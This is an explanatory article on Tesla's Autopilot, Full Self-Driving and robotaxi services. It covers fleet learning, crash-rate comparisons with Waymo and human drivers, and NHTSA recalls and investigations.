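# Public tolerance for imperfect autonomous systems: Tesla's self-driving cars and what they suggest for robots that learn

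## What did Tesla put on the road, and why was it disputed?

Public tolerance for imperfect autonomous systems is the willingness of customers, bystanders, regulators and courts to let machines that still make mistakes keep working among people. Most of the evidence about it comes from cars, and Tesla, the electric-car maker run by Elon Musk, has the longest public record. Tesla has sold driving software to ordinary owners since 2015, has changed it many times, and now also carries paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, instead kept its cars in its own fleet. Arguments about Tesla's approach started early and continue because it put unfinished software in the hands of a very large number of people.

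### Who has to watch the road

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5, published by the standards body SAE International. Nearly all of the Tesla dispute concerns the difference between Level 2 and Level 4.

At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. The driver remains fully responsible at all times, including for obeying traffic law, according to *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects. At Level 4, driverless operation, the system does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped district or a range of weather, and no one in the car has to watch the road. The system must reach a safe stop without human help, though a remote operator, a person elsewhere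 who advises or controls the vehicle, may still help when it gets stuck.

The automation levels describe who is responsible, and only indirectly how well the car drives. A system can drive for hours without a mistake and still be Level 2, because its maker relies on a person to catch the next one. So when a supervised car runs a red light, both the software and the supervision have failed, and someone who sees only the result cannot easily tell how much each is to blame.

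### From Autopilot to the Cybercab

Tesla released Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, as a download. CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla's Autopilot mode is here* (2015) dates the release to 14 October 2015 and says it was available to up to 60,000 owners of the Model S saloon; Fehrenbacher (2015), in *These are Tesla's new autopilot features*, gives the date as 15 October. With Autopilot, the cars could hold a motorway lane, keep their distance from traffic, change lanes when the driver tapped the indicator, and park. In its announcement, quoted by GPS World, Tesla told owners that the driver was "still responsible for, and ultimately in control of, the car" and that truly driverless cars were "a few years away".

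A year later Tesla began selling a more ambitious option called "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), which did not yet exist as working software. The first customers received a test version, FSD Beta, in October 2020. It extended the automation from highways to city streets. Tesla opened the test to all North American buyers of the option in late 2022 and changed the label to FSD (Supervised) in 2024. It is still a Level 2 system, and a footnote in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that it "does not make the vehicle autonomous". The same document reports 1.48 million active subscriptions at the end of June 2026, a figure that includes people who bought the software outright.

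The robotaxi service is a separate product that grew out of the same software. It began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with Model Y cars and a safety monitor, an employee who could intervene, in the front passenger seat. Tesla tested empty cars that December and in January 2026 started removing monitors from customer rides "on a limited basis" (Tesla North, *Tesla Q4 Earnings*, 2026). Musk described the unmonitored rides as "randomly selected paid rides" (Fortune, 2026). Tesla had about 500 robotaxis across Austin and San Francisco at the time. A second Tesla followed the unmonitored cars at first, but the company had ended this practice by late January, according to MarketBeat.

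| Date | What Tesla put on the road | Who watched the road |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Autopilot | The owner |
| October 2020 | FSD Beta, for a first group of customers | The owner |
| June 2025 | Robotaxi rides in Austin | A safety monitor |
| January 2026 | Some Austin rides without monitors | Nobody in the car |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston | Nobody in the car |
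| July 2026 | Unsupervised rides in Miami, Orlando and Tampa | Nobody in the car |
| 3 September 2026 | Commercial Cybercab service in Austin | Nobody in the car |

The April dates come from Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and the July dates come from its next update. The September date comes from a government document, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened a review of the vehicle on the day the service began.

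The Cybercab is a two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. A passenger who wants to get out presses a stop button, and the car pulls over when it is safe and connects the passenger to a support line (Xinhua, *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin*, 2026). Tesla had only 45 Cybercabs registered in Texas on the eve of the launch. Dallas became the second city in November (The Daily Car News, *Tesla expands driverless Cybercab service to Dallas, its second city*, 2026). That month Tesla also put the car on sale to the public at $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 a month for the software (Klender, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*, 2026). A privately owned Cybercab works only inside Tesla's mapped zones, and its owner can't drive it manually outside them because it has no controls.

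### How errors become training data

Tesla's case for selling unfinished software rests on fleet learning, which uses data from many deployed machines to improve one shared model. The learning happens through Tesla's computers rather than in each car on its own, roughly as follows:

Tesla's cars collect examples of situations that the software handles badly. A car can save a short recording of its camera video, speed and steering when the driver takes over, or when the software, running in the background, chooses a different manoeuvre from the driver's. The car later uploads the recording, and engineers look for similar cases. In April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, gave the example of a bicycle strapped to the back of a car, which the network kept detecting as a separate bicycle. The team requested similar images from the fleet, labelled them correctly and trained the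 network on them.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns images into driving, to bring its output on the collected examples closer to the right answer. Tesla does this at two computing clusters in Texas, rated at more than 90 and more than 115 megawatts in Tesla's mid-2026 update. Engineers test the retrained network on old recordings and simulated scenes, employees drive with it, and a limited group of customers gets it before Tesla sends the update over the air to everyone else. The new version meets new hard cases, which are used in the next round of training. Tesla has a lot of driving to draw on. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, put the distance driven on FSD (Supervised) at over six billion miles by October 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

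NHTSA found that several Teslas using FSD had run a red light at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. The agency understood that Tesla had since acted to address it, but did not describe the remedy. Tesla may have retrained the network or made a change as small as correcting a map, and a repair at one junction is weak evidence about how FSD handles red lights elsewhere.

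The same loop can also make a car worse. Training minimises an average error over all the examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here θ stands for the weights, x_i for a recorded situation, y_i for the desired behaviour in it, and ℓ for the size of the mistake. Every situation shares the same weights, and the formula minimises the average mistake without requiring each case to come out at least as good as before. If engineers add thousands of clips in which the car should have waited, the average can fall even though behaviour in some rarer situation gets worse. For example, a car that has learned to wait at doubtful signals might begin to hesitate at plain green ones. Only testing can catch these problems, and it will miss them in situations that nobody thought to test.

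Engineers call such a loss a regression. In October 2021 Tesla's own testers found that FSD Beta 10.3 had become worse at some left turns at traffic lights. Tesla released the version after a short delay, customers reported false collision warnings, and Musk withdrew it within a day or so. He said that no internal team could test every hardware configuration in all conditions. A more ordinary software fault caused the false warnings, so retraining is not the only way an update can go wrong. Regressions make supervision especially difficult. A driver who has used one version for months knows roughly where it fails and watches more closely there, but an update can change where it fails overnight.

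### The names and the promises

The most basic complaint about Full Self-Driving is that its name could make drivers less attentive, when the system requires their constant attention. In October 2026, Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading because the system does not take over the whole driving task. Tesla had already offered to call it "Tesla Assisted Driving", the name it now uses in Europe (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). n-tv counted this as the system's second renaming (*Tesla nennt Fahrassistent nicht mehr selbstfahrend*, 2026). In the United States, Tesla still sells it as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", for $99 a month.

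Since 2015, Tesla has responded by telling drivers that they are responsible, and the product's name now includes the word "Supervised." These warnings are accurate, but they contradict the words "Full Self-Driving." Tesla was willing to drop those words in Europe, which makes it hard to argue that the product needs them. The rest of the pitch has changed less. Lambert found that Tesla still promises on its new German page that the car drives "almost anywhere" under supervision, and that the page still ends with a section on the autonomous future.

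Nearly all the dates Tesla has promised for its self-driving cars have been wrong. In April 2019 Musk predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020; Tesla had none in service until 2025. He then said that robotaxis would reach half the US population by the end of 2025, and later cut this to eight to ten metropolitan areas. Tesla missed both targets, as a news report carried by LexisNexis noted, and Musk next forecast that they would reach a quarter to half of the United States by the end of 2026. In October 2026 the unsupervised service covered parts of six metropolitan areas. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) describes most of the zones as small parts of their cities, with slow routes that largely avoid highways.

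Owners who paid for the original option are still waiting for unsupervised driving, which Tesla now says will reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. Elluswamy described the first stage as owners adding their cars to Tesla's managed robotaxi fleet, which is much less than a car that can take its owner anywhere while they sleep. People with older cars have a further worry, because Tesla has given their computers only "v14 lite", a cut-down version of the newest software. A question about upgrading those computers was among the five most popular from shareholders before the October 2026 earnings call, but the company passed over it, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

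Tesla attributes its delays to caution. Musk said in January 2026 that the company was putting the avoidance of injuries and serious accidents first, which is consistent with its slow, city-by-city removal of monitors. Some of the delays have also been short. In October 2025 Musk expected much of Austin to be free of monitors by the end of the year, and the first customer rides without them came a few weeks after that deadline, though on a smaller scale. But caution doesn't explain why Musk's next prediction is just as bold after a date slips. On 3 December 2026 he told shareholders he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year", while also saying "We have to be careful about the expansion", according to *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026). The record so far suggests that Tesla tends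 to deliver a narrower version of what it promised, often years late.

### Cameras alone

The first Autopilot cars carried a camera, a forward radar and 12 ultrasonic sensors (Bowers, 2015, *Tesla introduces Autopilot Version 7.0*). Tesla began leaving the radar out of new cars in 2021 and the ultrasonic sensors in 2022. It has never fitted its production cars with lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar.

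Critics say the cars need a second kind of sensor to catch what the cameras miss. A camera system has to infer distance from images, which glare, fog or darkness can ruin. Suppose, for illustration, that cameras miss an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters and a second kind of sensor misses it once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both miss it only once in ten million. Tesla replies that people drive by sight, on roads built for sight, and that extra sensors create problems too. When radar reports an obstacle and the cameras show an empty road, the software has to rely on one of them, and Tesla's engineers blamed radar for needless braking under bridges.

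Both arguments are partly right. Heavy rain degrades both cameras and lidar, so their failures are not fully independent, and adding a second sensor helps less than multiplying their failure rates implies. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will also brake for the false alarms of both. Still, software can be improved to handle conflicting signals better, whereas no amount of training will let a camera-only system detect a pedestrian who left no trace in the image. Since January 2026, Tesla has shown that cameras can support driverless service on selected streets. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports the company's own summary of the first months. Determining whether cameras are enough at higher speeds, in bad weather and over far greater distances requires crash data, and 380,000 miles provides very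 little.

### People who never agreed to take part

Owners who switch on FSD and passengers who ride in robotaxis have accepted Tesla's terms, but a cyclist in the next lane shares the risk of each new version without having agreed to it. Critics call this an experiment on the public. Learner drivers also put strangers at risk, but each learner drives only one car, while a faulty update can reach a whole fleet. NHTSA's 2025 investigation covered an estimated 2.9 million vehicles.

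Tesla's main answer is that a supervising driver is there to stop the software's errors from harming anyone else. The company also claims that supervised cars crash far less often than average ones, and its supporters add a moral argument for releasing the software early. But even an attentive driver needs time to intervene, and in some of the incidents reported to NHTSA, the car moved into an opposing lane with little warning or opportunity to do so. For the robotaxis, which have no driver, Tesla points to its gradual rollout, in which it used monitors first, then a chase car, and kept to small zones throughout.

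Bystanders have few ways to check any of this themselves. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's service still runs on FSD (Supervised) with an employee at the wheel. Lambert thinks this is because Tesla is reluctant to give California's motor vehicle department the data the state requires for anything above Level 2. Tesla's own update cites only its operating permit there.

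## How often do self-driving cars fail compared with human drivers?

Waymo's driverless cars injure people far less often than human drivers do on the same streets, and outside researchers have found much the same. Drivers who use FSD (Supervised) probably have fewer serious crashes than people who drive similar Teslas themselves, but the difference is closer to a factor of two than to the seven or ten that Tesla has advertised. Tesla's driverless robotaxis haven't yet driven far enough for anyone to tell whether they're safer than human drivers. A good result for one company's cars is weak evidence about another company's cars, or about driverless cars if the result came from supervised ones.

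### Waymo against local drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The reduction was 95% for crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, which works out at about three where human drivers would have had 58.

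The main difficulty in comparing crashes per mile is counting the same things for self-driving cars and human drivers. Waymo takes human crashes from police records in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, where its own mileage is still small, and gives more weight to the districts its cars visit most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment, which favors Waymo, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

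The comparison depends more on which human drivers are used. Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles, largely because human drivers crash much more often in San Francisco. Waymo therefore advises against using a national average for the comparison.

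The human figure also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re in which Waymo's cars, over 25 million miles, led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving models from 2018 to 2021. The age of people's cars therefore explains very little of the gap. There is no equivalent comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

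The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It used crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates, non-crashes, and crashes that an ordinary driver probably wouldn't have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, and it had 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage, so the check isn't wholly independent, but it used a different method and still found a large reduction in injuries.

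### Tesla's tenfold claim

Tesla's figures need much more correction. Its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said in July 2025 that a car on FSD was ten times safer than one with a human driver. That November, Tesla revised its method and lowered the figure to seven. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the company, reports that a year later Tesla was advertising nine times fewer major collisions.

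In early 2026, Tesla reported 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles on FSD (Supervised) in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That is one every 5.3 million miles. Tesla put the American average at one every 660,000 miles, or eight times as often.

Tesla defines a major collision as, roughly, one violent enough to set off the airbags. But its American average comes from a federal survey of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away, and many such crashes never trigger an airbag. Tesla says this survey is the closest match among the federal databases, since about 72% of the crashes in the broader police-report survey only damaged property. It also says unreported crashes and other differences could make its American average too high or too low.

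In May 2026 Reuters published an investigation of these claims by Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy (reprinted in full by Carrier Management, 2026). They found that the federal survey Tesla used also records whether airbags deployed, which allows a closer comparison. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison, and Tesla's advantage fell from tenfold to about threefold. He did not accept the threefold figure as a measure of safety either. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average American vehicle, and newer cars of most makes have automatic braking and blind-spot warnings that prevent crashes whoever is driving. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters called the result misleading marketing.

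Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla's November 2025 data release was too flawed to show anything useful. That is a fair criticism of Tesla's comparison with the average American vehicle, but Tesla has since produced a better comparison.

### Teslas against Teslas

To win approval in Europe, Tesla compiled a dossier that compares its cars with each other. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard gives crash rates by road type for FSD (Supervised) and for manually driven Teslas with automatic braking and similar safety features switched on. The same sensors record crashes for both groups, and Tesla separately counts cars from the first years of production, which lack those features. The table shows major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025.

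| Type of road | FSD (Supervised) | Person driving | Share of FSD miles | Share of miles with a person driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 63% | 46% |
| Main through road | 0.144 | 0.459 | 11% | 10% |
| Busy local road | 0.383 | 0.760 | 22% | 33% |
| Minor local road | 0.597 | 0.999 | 4% | 11% |

FSD users had fewer major collisions per mile than people driving manually on every type of road. Across all roads combined, their rate was 2.5 times lower, partly because they drove a larger share of their miles on highways, where crashes are less frequent. Manual drivers would have had about 750 major collisions if they had driven the same distance on the same mix of roads at their own crash rates. FSD users had 382, about half as many.

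A shift toward city driving can also make the software look worse than it is. Motorhead notes that city miles rose from 36% to 42% of FSD driving between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. That would raise the overall crash rate even if FSD performed exactly as before on each type of road. Motorhead also counts 950 airbag crashes with Tesla's driver assistance engaged in the first nine months of 2026, well over twice as many as a year earlier. But this figure includes both Autopilot and FSD, and owners were driving many more miles on FSD, so the count alone doesn't show whether the system got worse.

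Half as many major collisions would still be a very large benefit if the software caused the reduction, but it might not have. Tesla acknowledges in its dossier that the comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic, time of day or road difficulty, and that drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Reuters cites research showing that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic because it feels unsafe there. If they take the wheel for the hardest mile of each trip, any crash in that mile counts against human driving. The bias may be small or large, and only Tesla has the records that would help to measure it.

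Tesla has also begun to publish customer data from Europe, where about 70,000 people used the system between April and August 2026. EVWire reports 4.1 times fewer crashes over 102 million kilometres. This early result is encouraging, but the distance is about a thirtieth of the 2025 North American total, and the comparison is still affected by when people choose to use the system.

### The driver who catches the mistake

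Even a perfectly fair comparison of this kind would not show how often the software would have crashed on its own, which is what matters most for a driverless car. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 5,000 miles and the driver fails to correct one in 1,000. With the driver supervising, the car would crash once every five million miles, close to Tesla's published rate. Without the driver, it would crash every 5,000 miles. Crash statistics for FSD (Supervised) are equally consistent with this software and with software that almost never makes mistakes.

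Nine former data labellers, who annotated driving clips for Tesla, described some of those mistakes to Reuters. They had seen clips of FSD cars hitting animals without braking, failing to pull over for emergency vehicles and nearly hitting children. Two recalled drivers taking over at the last second because the software had not recognised a pedestrian in a crossing. Reuters did not see the videos, and because the labellers' job was partly to review failures, their accounts can't show how rare failures are. Still, the accounts suggest that drivers prevent serious crashes, which are then missing from the statistics.

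Counting necessary interventions would better measure how often the cars fail. Two screens in Tesla's Utah office showed the miles driven between these interventions, and one former employee said the number went up and down "like the stock market" without consistent improvement. According to Tesla's dossier, drivers have been switching FSD off less often. The two accounts may cover different months, and drivers also switch FSD off for reasons unrelated to danger, such as parking.

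Handovers also complicate crash counts. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at impact or within the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes the wheel and crashes six seconds later, Tesla's FSD figure leaves out the crash. The longer window includes some crashes that the driver alone caused. Publishing both counts would show how much the choice of window affects the total.

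Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised most of these objections in a letter to NHTSA on 16 June 2026. The letter, released by Senator Markey's office (2026), repeats Reuters' findings on airbags, vehicle age and the five-second window, so it is not separate evidence for them. Citing Koopman, the senators add that Tesla learns of crashes through the car's own data connection. If an impact destroys the equipment, Tesla receives no record, so the worst crashes are the most likely to be missing from its data. The senators asked NHTSA whether it had ever independently evaluated Tesla's claims.

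### What counts as a crash

Critics of Tesla's robotaxis have also compared different kinds of crashes. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin up to mid-January 2026, when safety monitors were still on board. That is one crash every 57,000 miles. Fortune compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for a typical driver, which made the robotaxis look four times worse. But Tesla's statistics only count a minor collision if the impact nearly sets off the airbags or seat-belt tensioners, whereas companies must report much gentler contacts to NHTSA. The comparison is therefore biased against the robotaxis, while Tesla's airbag comparison was biased in their favor.

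Some reported crashes are hardly crashes. In September 2026 a robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour near roadworks in Dallas, and one of its two passengers later reported seeking medical care. Federal records list the incident as a collision with a fixed object and a minor injury with hospitalisation, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. The Cybercab's crashes also varied in severity. It had eight in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of these happened in driverless service at no more than about 5 miles an hour, while both crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver.

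Many of the crashes reported by the rest of the industry are also minor. IIHS judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes it examined were serious enough for an ordinary person to report, and Waymo calculates that in 41% of its reported collisions, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. A total crash count is therefore of little use unless it is broken down by severity.

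Fault is harder to determine, because Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever caused it, and treats blame as a legal question. Of 33 Waymo reports from August and September 2025 in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records*, 18 list the car's speed as zero, so in many cases somebody probably drove into a stationary Waymo. The figures by crash type are consistent with this. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A stationary car can still be at fault, since a robotaxi that stops where no human would can cause the crash behind it. Counting every crash is the safer rule because it doesn't let a company decide which ones were its fault.

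The newsletter Motorhead found five reports in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi when it crashed, three of them since the company began removing monitors in January 2026. It found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. In four of the five Tesla crashes, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. These four further complicate the comparison with human drivers, because a person was driving at the time of the crash but the software had created the need for one.

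### How much 380,000 clean miles can prove

Tesla claimed in July 2026 that its cars had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident, and a short calculation shows how strong this evidence is.

Let p be the chance of an incident in any one mile, and assume that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without an incident is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest incident rate that a clean record still leaves reasonably open, set that chance to 5%:

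(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is very small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if no incidents occur in n miles, the true rate is below about 3/n per mile with 95% confidence. Tesla's 380,000 miles without an incident therefore rule out a rate higher than about one per 127,000 miles, but they don't show how far below that the true rate is.

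Human drivers easily meet that standard. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 308,000. At that rate, they would average 1.2 injury crashes over 380,000 miles, with a 29% chance of having none. Tesla would need about 920,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars injure people less often than those drivers do.

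The word "notable" weakens the claim further, because it has no standard meaning and clearly does not mean "reported". Motorhead counts three driverless crashes in May and three in June, all before the call. In July, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four newly filed Tesla reports, including one about a collision that happened while a remote operator was controlling the car. All of these incidents may have been trivial, but Compton's headline figure covers only those that Tesla considered worth noting.

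By the end of September, the driverless fleet had 24 reported crashes in nearly two million miles, including nine in August, again by Motorhead's count. Both totals are uncertain. The newsletter tallied the crashes from federal reports, and NHTSA acknowledges that companies have sometimes filed driver-assistance crashes as driverless ones and vice versa. Nobody can check the mileage against federal records, because NHTSA doesn't collect it.

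If both numbers are right, the average is one crash every 83,000 miles. Chance alone makes this average uncertain. Crash counts vary according to a Poisson distribution, so 24 observed crashes are consistent at the 95% level with a true average of about 15.4 to 35.7 over the same distance, or between one crash every 130,000 miles and one every 56,000.

Whether Tesla's robotaxis crash more or less often than human drivers depends almost entirely on how many of their 24 crashes were serious enough for police to hear about. According to Waymo's page, the national rate is 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles. If police would have heard about all 24, Tesla's rate was 12 per million miles, nearly four times as high. If they would have heard about only 22%, the share IIHS found across the industry, Tesla's rate was 2.6, slightly lower than the national rate. Tesla's true share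 is probably somewhat higher than 22%, since NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial contacts in 2025, but nobody has published a figure for it.

The Austin zone was also unusually easy to prepare for. Former employees told Reuters that Tesla filmed it for months before the launch and trained the software on particular manoeuvres on particular streets. The crash rate there may not hold in a district where Tesla has prepared less.

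### Why deaths remain uncertain

People fear deaths most, but deaths are too rare to measure reliably in most fleets. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average about three over the 271 million miles Waymo has covered. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as the average driver, they would still have about a one-in-six chance of covering that distance with no more than one death, so a low count would prove little. Waymo says that it lacks the mileage for a statistically meaningful result, and for now it includes deaths in its category for serious injuries.

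In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were less deadly than human drivers. They got this figure by applying the rule of three to the death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would have taken about 12 and a half years to drive that far, so they concluded that companies could not prove this by test driving before launch. Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached that distance by carrying passengers. Its large reduction in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, though the evidence is indirect.

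Tesla owners had driven 8.2 billion miles on supervised FSD by early 2026. Average American drivers would have had nearly 100 fatal injuries over that distance, easily enough for a comparison, but there is no reliable count of deaths on FSD. Tesla keeps its underlying crash data secret and redacts the details of the driver-assistance crashes it must report to NHTSA, claiming that they are confidential business information.

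On 22 August 2026, a Tesla Model Y left Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, crossed the grass median, struck a tree and hit an oncoming SUV, killing the SUV's driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, and local coverage did not mention automation. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla had marked its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". Because the report is redacted, the public cannot tell whether the car was using Autopilot or FSD, or what the system did before the car left the road. The driver may also have taken over before the crash, since the federal window covers the 30 seconds leading up to it. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported more matches with the same information missing.

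These four deaths do not show that FSD is more dangerous than a human driver, or even that the software caused any of them. But without the redacted details, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can match each death to the system in use and calculate a death rate from that system's mileage. The senators write that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds such details, and they ask NHTSA to require reporting of mileage, road type and the data behind any public safety claim. IIHS, whose findings favour driverless cars, also wants the reporting system improved before these fleets grow much larger.

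## How did regulators and courts respond to Tesla, and what did Tesla change?

NHTSA has investigated Tesla's driver assistance almost continuously since August 2021, but it has never made the company turn the software off. Tesla has recalled millions of cars at the agency's urging, usually through software updates, and California got the company to stop using the name Autopilot to advertise its cars. The heaviest penalty came from a Miami jury, which in August 2025 held Tesla partly responsible for a death and awarded about $243 million. Tesla has appealed.

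### How a defect case proceeds

American carmakers do not need government approval to sell a new model. They certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and airbags, and NHTSA later tests a sample of models. None of the standards specifies how well driver-assistance software must handle junctions or lane changes, so Tesla could release FSD Beta to customers without first demonstrating the software's performance to NHTSA.

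NHTSA's leverage comes from a separate power over safety defects, which a car can have even if it meets every standard. A case usually starts with complaints from owners or crash reports from manufacturers. In a preliminary evaluation, investigators collect these and question the company, then either close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis. In that second stage, they run technical tests, demand more data and compare the car with other makers' models. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA typically finishes this stage within 18 months, then either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

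In a recall, the manufacturer must fix a safety defect for free. NHTSA can order a recall, but it has to defend the order in court if the company resists, so it nearly always asks first, and the company nearly always agrees. A recall the company agrees to counts as voluntary, even if NHTSA requested it.

Tesla normally carries out a recall by sending cars a software update, so owners rarely have to visit a workshop. Musk has said the word "recall" is "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for such updates. But unlike an ordinary update, a recall obliges Tesla to describe the defect publicly, notify every owner and report how many cars have received the remedy.

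### Rolling stops

Tesla designed an early version of FSD Beta to roll through some stop signs. At junctions where every road had a stop sign, the car could continue at up to 5.6 miles an hour if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Human drivers often do the same. NHTSA objected that this was illegal and raised the risk of a crash, and after two meetings in January 2022 Tesla agreed to disable the feature in nearly 54,000 cars. Musk maintained that the feature had been safe.

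In February 2023, Tesla issued a larger recall, covering about 363,000 cars. NHTSA had told Tesla that FSD Beta could fail to stop fully at stop signs, drive straight from a turn-only lane, enter a junction on a yellow light without enough care, and respond badly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis, but it recalled the cars and sent them an update. It knew of 18 warranty claims that might be connected with the problem and of no injuries.

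Some of these mistakes came back. NHTSA opened its next investigation of traffic violations in October 2025, and its evidence included 11 reports of cars on FSD going straight from turn-only lanes or turning from lanes meant for through traffic. Tesla had replaced most of FSD's hand-written driving rules with a neural network in early 2024, so a repair made in 2023 may no longer have worked.

### Keeping the driver's attention

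Tesla's biggest recall, in December 2023, mainly concerned whether drivers paid attention while using Autopilot. It covered just over two million cars, nearly every Tesla then on American roads, and followed a two-year investigation of Autopilot crashes by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in a lawsuit over one such crash, summarises the agency's conclusions. NHTSA found that people came to rely on Autopilot because it did so much of the driving and was so easy to switch on, and that its warnings did too little to keep them attentive. It found crashes in which the driver reacted late or not at all across every version of Tesla's hardware. The agency also called the name "Autopilot" misleading because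 it suggests that the driver is not in control. Other makers generally used words such as "assist".

Tesla again disputed the analysis and again recalled the cars. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention, and suspended Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. It did not restrict Autosteer to the roads Tesla had designed it for.

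In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether this remedy was adequate, citing 20 crashes since the recall. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. These cases show that inattentive drivers could still crash with the new warnings in place, but without mileage figures there is no way to tell from them whether the update lowered the crash rate.

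### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2.88 million cars, essentially every Tesla in the country with FSD. It began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In six of the crashes, a car using FSD ran a red light at a junction, and four of those crashes injured someone. At least some of the cars had stopped completely, then set off while the light was still red. Another 22 reports described cars that entered oncoming lanes, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. By December 2025, the agency had about 80 reports of violations.

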